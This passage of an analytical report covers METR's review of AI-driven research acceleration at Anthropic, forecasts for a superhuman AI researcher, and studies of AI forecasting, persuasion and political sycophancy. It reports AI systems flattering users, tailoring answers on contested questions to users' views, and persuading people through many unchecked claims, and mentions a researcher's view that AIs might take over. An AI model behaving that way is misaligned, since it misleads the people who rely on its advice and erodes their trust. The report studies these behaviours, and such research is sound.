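METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps about 80 percent" in Bot Mutiny's summary. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life", or early hints that this might soon change.

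### The missing evidence

Readers can't check the most important steps. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said this information could help its competitors. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even publishing all of it might not have settled the dispute.

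The process also raised some doubts. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making AI more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. It criticised them anyway, which is some reason to trust its judgment on the rest.

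Anthropic had reached similar numbers on its own. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of the same document was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 times and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. At that figure, the public statement would be true but not very informative.

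In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### How a doubling becomes 1.7x

Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI alone was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. A simple way to get this number is to assign 80% of the extra speed to AI:

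AI-driven pace = 1 + 0.8 × (total pace − 1)

| Total pace | Source of the figure | AI-driven pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | Index with all developers' models | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | Index with Anthropic's models | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | High figure that would not surprise METR | 2.60 |

The result is sensitive to both inputs. If AI caused only half of the increase to a 1.9x pace, its contribution would be 1.45x. With the estimate for all developers, it would be about 1.3x, the top of the range that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

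The 1.7x covers all AI progress, including gains from larger training runs, so it is not comparable with the progress multipliers of 5 and 25 in the April 2025 takeoff forecast, which cover only software. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in that forecast that about half of progress comes from software. If AI speeds up only that half, 1.7x overall requires software to improve 2.4 times as fast, since (1 + 2.4) / 2 = 1.7. The 2.4 is about half the multiplier of 5 that they gave the superhuman coder.

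According to Lifland and colleagues' comparison, the fictional company in *AI 2027* doesn't get this much help from AI until five months later. Uplift was one of the weakest parts of the February grading, but nine months later a closely related measure was ahead of schedule. Either AI's contribution rose very fast during 2026 or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong. Both estimates rest partly on guesses, so the second explanation is a serious possibility.

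Even with Kokotajlo's August inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the forecasters' own model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

A doubling of progress requires far more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. She works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic project and did not see the unredacted report. Her argument has three steps:

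1. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9.
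3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. She settles on about 10.

An uplift of 10 is as if researchers had ten days of working time for every calendar day, which is different from giving each of them nine assistants. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own uplift at about 12, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well.

The match is less reassuring than it looks, because an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and the second step assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. Someone who doubts a tenfold uplift, since AI can't yet do the most important work alone, could also take that doubt as evidence that AI caused less than 80% of the acceleration.

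Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is the plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it might meet the threshold imminently.

### From 1.7x to a date for SAR

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new evidence into a date for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR):

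| Method | What it does | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste | Extends recent improvement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Extends the growing effect that each point of capability has on software research | July or December 2027 |
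| Anthropic's automation levels | Extends the company's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Assumes that software improvements alone can sustain runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends employees' estimates of their own speedup exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it includes the research speedup from further automation, which most of the simple methods leave out. Its runs also tend to start with better research taste. When the forecasters kept only runs that also had a 1.2x speedup in May 2026, the dates moved later, because those runs had slower growth.

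For uplift per ECI point, the earlier date assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and caused the whole speedup since then. The later date takes employees' estimates at face value, and the latest date in the table also depends on those estimates. The forecasters think employees may overestimate uplift, but that assuming exponential growth may be too cautious.

Six methods mostly give dates in 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because they share much of their data. Most depend on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, and an error in either would move several dates together.

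All the forecasters came to expect SAR in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and to give Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's report was the biggest single reason for these forecasts. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### Why the model missed

Lifland and colleagues considered wrong inputs and flaws in the model's structure as possible explanations, but their analysis was highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AIs that have nearly reached the Automated Coder (AC) milestone.

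In the filtered runs, AI has better research taste. The model can therefore reproduce METR's estimate without any change to its structure, as long as AI's judgment was better than the forecasters had assumed.

Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for coding uplift may also have been too long. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4 in April and about 12 in the autumn. If the two figures are comparable, the part above 1 grew from 3 to 11 in six or seven months, doubling about every three and a half months. That is almost exactly the doubling time he had decided against using in August.

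Cotra's 2020 model of when transformative AI would arrive did well at predicting how much companies would spend. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and Scott Alexander later put the real figure at about 200%. That mistake, together with a few smaller errors in the same direction, was enough to throw off the whole forecast.

### Reactions to the new forecasts

The new forecasts spread quickly. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported to a government technology audience that experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz wrote that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AIs might take over within six to 12 months and had called for a pause, and that Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030.

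Some people doubt that the data show a lasting acceleration. If the graph includes only Anthropic's public models, progress looks like a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, and the case for a faster trend depends on internal models that outsiders can't test. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched it well, which would still be a substantial acceleration. But a one-off jump is no reason to expect another, so forecasters who treat it as part of the trend will expect SAR too early.

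Others accept that progress accelerated but question the cause. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published before METR's study, Epoch AI (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On this explanation, progress sped up because people had invented a better kind of AI, and AI did not need to do the research. However, reasoning models appeared in 2024, so METR's comparison period already includes some of their effect.

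Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later grew less comfortable with them. The only alternative explanation METR ruled out was faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli proposes another, that researchers had more computing power for experiments. This is probably the most important alternative, because extra chips would make researchers more productive in much the same way as AI help would.

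A similar argument followed METR's November 24 analysis of a recent acceleration in how well OpenAI's models predict text during pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replied that METR should have considered another possible explanation, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. The gains from two years of ordinary human research would then have arrived all at once, followed by gains from larger training runs that the company couldn't do before. If this is what happened, progress should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

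Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with new data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks AI completes inside those companies. At 80% success, the time horizons that forecasters infer from capability scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

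The forecasters expected some gap between METR's tests and real projects. Lifland's April 2025 thresholds for a superhuman coder, six months on real projects and 10 years on METR's tests, implied a ratio of 20. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 are somewhat higher. His stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. If that continues, AI could keep improving along METR's trend without getting much closer to replacing the engineers at an AI company.

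Mowshowitz accepts most of METR's findings but thinks some people are overreacting. He didn't expect so many people to be surprised, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing this kind of acceleration for months. He thinks people who changed their forecasts sharply in November were mostly correcting an earlier mistake. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a lot, so he wants plans that work whether or not SAR arrives that soon. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028.

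## What has been observed of AI strategic judgment

Forecasters can use uplift to roughly track AI's progress towards automating research, but they have no comparable measure for strategic advice. So far, people can check only a few predictions and some narrower abilities, such as forecasting world events or giving the same answer regardless of what the person asking hopes to hear.

### Which predictions have come due

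Few predictions about AI advice in *AI 2027* could be checked by December 2026. In the chapter for late 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the leading model as "often sycophantic", meaning that it tells researchers what they want to hear. Studies from 2026 largely support this prediction, though they measured flattery of ordinary users. A more specific prediction, about flattery on political questions, isn't due until April 2027, but researchers have already tested something very similar.

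In the scenario, the Defense Department quietly begins hiring the leading AI company in late 2026. The Pentagon publicly announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. These contracts are little evidence of whether the Pentagon takes strategic advice from AI, because a defence ministry can buy AI for data analysis or cybersecurity without asking it what to do.

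Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) quotes a sceptical prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already near the limit at both tasks because so much depends on chance. Scott Alexander usually disagrees with them but couldn't find a decisive objection. He expected forecasting results to give a good idea of the answer within a year and to settle it within two.

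### AI against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no AI can have seen the answers in training. Some questions are about data series, such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. ForecastBench grades forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.09, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

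The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that superforecasters led the best AI by 0.017 points. AI had improved by 0.015 points in a year, so the gap equaled a little over a year of progress. The institute projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. It also projected parity in June for data questions and August for market questions. The projection was rough, since it makes little sense for the overall date to be later than both of these.

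The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models.

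The comparison is weakest on the human side. The superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, and the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss questions do better. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has a stake in the argument because it supplies superforecasters to clients.

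AI forecasters may be copying market prices. Forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters on the site in August and found that none, including the superforecasters' median, clearly beat the price. The market questions therefore can't show that AI or the superforecasters have better judgment than someone who repeats the price.

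Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI answer the same new questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus combined the professionals' answers into one team forecast and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

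| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros (0 = equal) | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, gives the latest result. The gap between the Pro and bot teams is small enough that it could easily be luck, although that doesn't prove the teams equal. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks it is close, though he works with a company that builds forecasting AI.

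Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since AI has caught up with the best human forecasters without clearly passing them. But the results count against the view that every part of strategic ability will come after the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). AI reached roughly the level of top forecasters in 2026, while even the AI Futures Project's shortened forecasts of November 2026 put SAR in 2027.

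### Why forecasting is only part of strategy

The tournament questions are precise, and someone else has already decided that they are worth asking. Most resolve within months, so developers can quickly find out which methods work. If AI learns checkable work faster, it should learn to answer questions like these before it learns the other parts of strategy.

Suppose a president is considering an export ban. A good forecaster can estimate the chance that the rival country retaliates by June. An adviser recommending a policy also has to think of alternatives, estimate what would happen under each, weigh a short-term gain against a risk ten years away, and notice when the president is asking the wrong question.

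Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that comes a little closer to measuring strategic judgment. It compared forecasts by an AI system, the market and superforecasters of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, partly because it relied on market prices. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. One correct forecast is little evidence of better judgment, but an AI that mostly repeats the consensus would be least useful as an adviser when the consensus is wrong.

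For now, long-range forecasts can only be compared with each other. Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. They put the probability at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring about the AIs' reasoning, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know until 2040.

The evidence on ability makes it less likely that AI will take a very long time to become a good strategist, because forecasting is an important part of the job and AI went from clearly worse at it than the experts to about level with them in roughly a year. The evidence doesn't settle when AI will become a good strategist.

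### Persuasion is not judgment

AI is already better than people at persuading others in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

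Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Coaching them on the AI's methods narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity. This result casts some doubt on the prediction that AI won't be much better at persuading people to act against their own interests, though the sacrifice was too small to refute it.

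In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI normally made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When it was limited to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners also couldn't tell who was making more false claims, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

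An official who feels well informed after talking to an AI therefore has little evidence that the advice was good. The effect also fades, from about 13 points to 2 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. But an AI adviser that someone consults every day can keep influencing them even if the effect of each conversation fades.

These were volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to persuade them. A minister with expert staff might be harder to win over. Still, the experiments show that AI can become able to win people's trust without having the judgment to deserve it, which supports the worry that people will rely on AI before it passes the other two tests. They don't show when AI will pass the ability test.

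### Do the answers change with the listener?

An honest adviser should reach the same conclusion whoever is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether six AI systems do this, using 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned opinion in small talk, asked a question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The users each system faced differed only in their views.

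On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position with every user, and it matched the user's side. Gemma, Google's open model, refused to take a position with any user. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a position to 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no other users, but it didn't shift towards their views. Grok 4.3 adapted its answers only to conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, where the answer is much more settled, five of the six systems didn't adapt their answers to the user.

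*AI 2027* describes a similar pattern in April 2027, when its AI gives firm answers to questions that have an accepted standard and flattering answers to the rest. Most strategic questions have no such standard. An AI can avoid flattery by refusing to answer, but then it gives little help to a president deciding whether to sign a treaty.

The problem is also hard for any one user to notice. An AI that gives liberals a liberal answer and conservatives a conservative one can have the same average score as an AI that gives everyone a balanced answer. Timoneda found that the newer of two Grok versions had stopped adapting to liberals on abortion but still adapted to conservatives, while its average position stayed flat. To detect this, a government would need to ask the same question from accounts with opposing views, and repeat the test after every update.

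The wording of a question can change a model's advice. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gave answers on opposite sides in 16.9% of pairs, and closed models did so in 4.2%. An official using either kind might never realise that the phrasing had decided the answer.

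A simple instruction may not stop models from deferring to a user's political views. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models policy dilemmas in areas such as the economy and diplomacy. Some models responded more to the opinion a user stated, others to a description of the user's political type, so a model that resists one may still be swayed by the other. Assigning five of the models a political persona, including a centrist one, changed their starting positions but had little effect on how far users could shift them.

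Training seems to help more. Anthropic studied conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found flattery in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). After Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on new guidance data, the rate for relationships was half that of Opus 4.6, and flattery also fell in other areas. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the conversations were about personal matters rather than statecraft, but the improvement beyond relationships is some evidence that less flattery in one area can carry over to others.

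Of the three tests, the honesty results most clearly support the prediction that trusted AI advisers will arrive late. AI systems sold in 2026 still gave different people different answers to contested questions.

### Leaders already ask AI for advice

Some senior politicians have asked chatbots for advice despite these problems. In March 2025, New Scientist published ChatGPT records from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, for example by asking what others had done and whether to consider the complete opposite.

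Both men used AI for advice on their work about two and a half years before the officials in *AI 2027* come to trust it. But asking for a second opinion falls far short of the reliance test, and neither report shows that AI changed a major decision.

AI can also reach decision-makers through the people who advise them. Good Judgment uses AI throughout its work for clients, from writing questions to writing reports, but always keeps people involved. Cost will lead others to do the same. Alexander's forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8, while he estimates that a team of human superforecasters would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take several weeks.

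Alexander expects businesses and political consultants to use AI forecasts before governments do. He doubts that better forecasts will quickly improve policy, since politicians already ignore experts who agree with each other. When he asked two forecasting systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, they gave 1% and 2.2%. His own movement is working towards such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside what the systems are good at, and remained hopeful.

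He may well be right, since nobody has tested these systems on such questions. But a leader could use the same reason to ignore any unwelcome forecast while accepting welcome ones. The evidence on reliance doesn't settle when leaders will act on AI advice in major decisions, but it counts against the idea that they will wait for proof of honesty before asking for advice.
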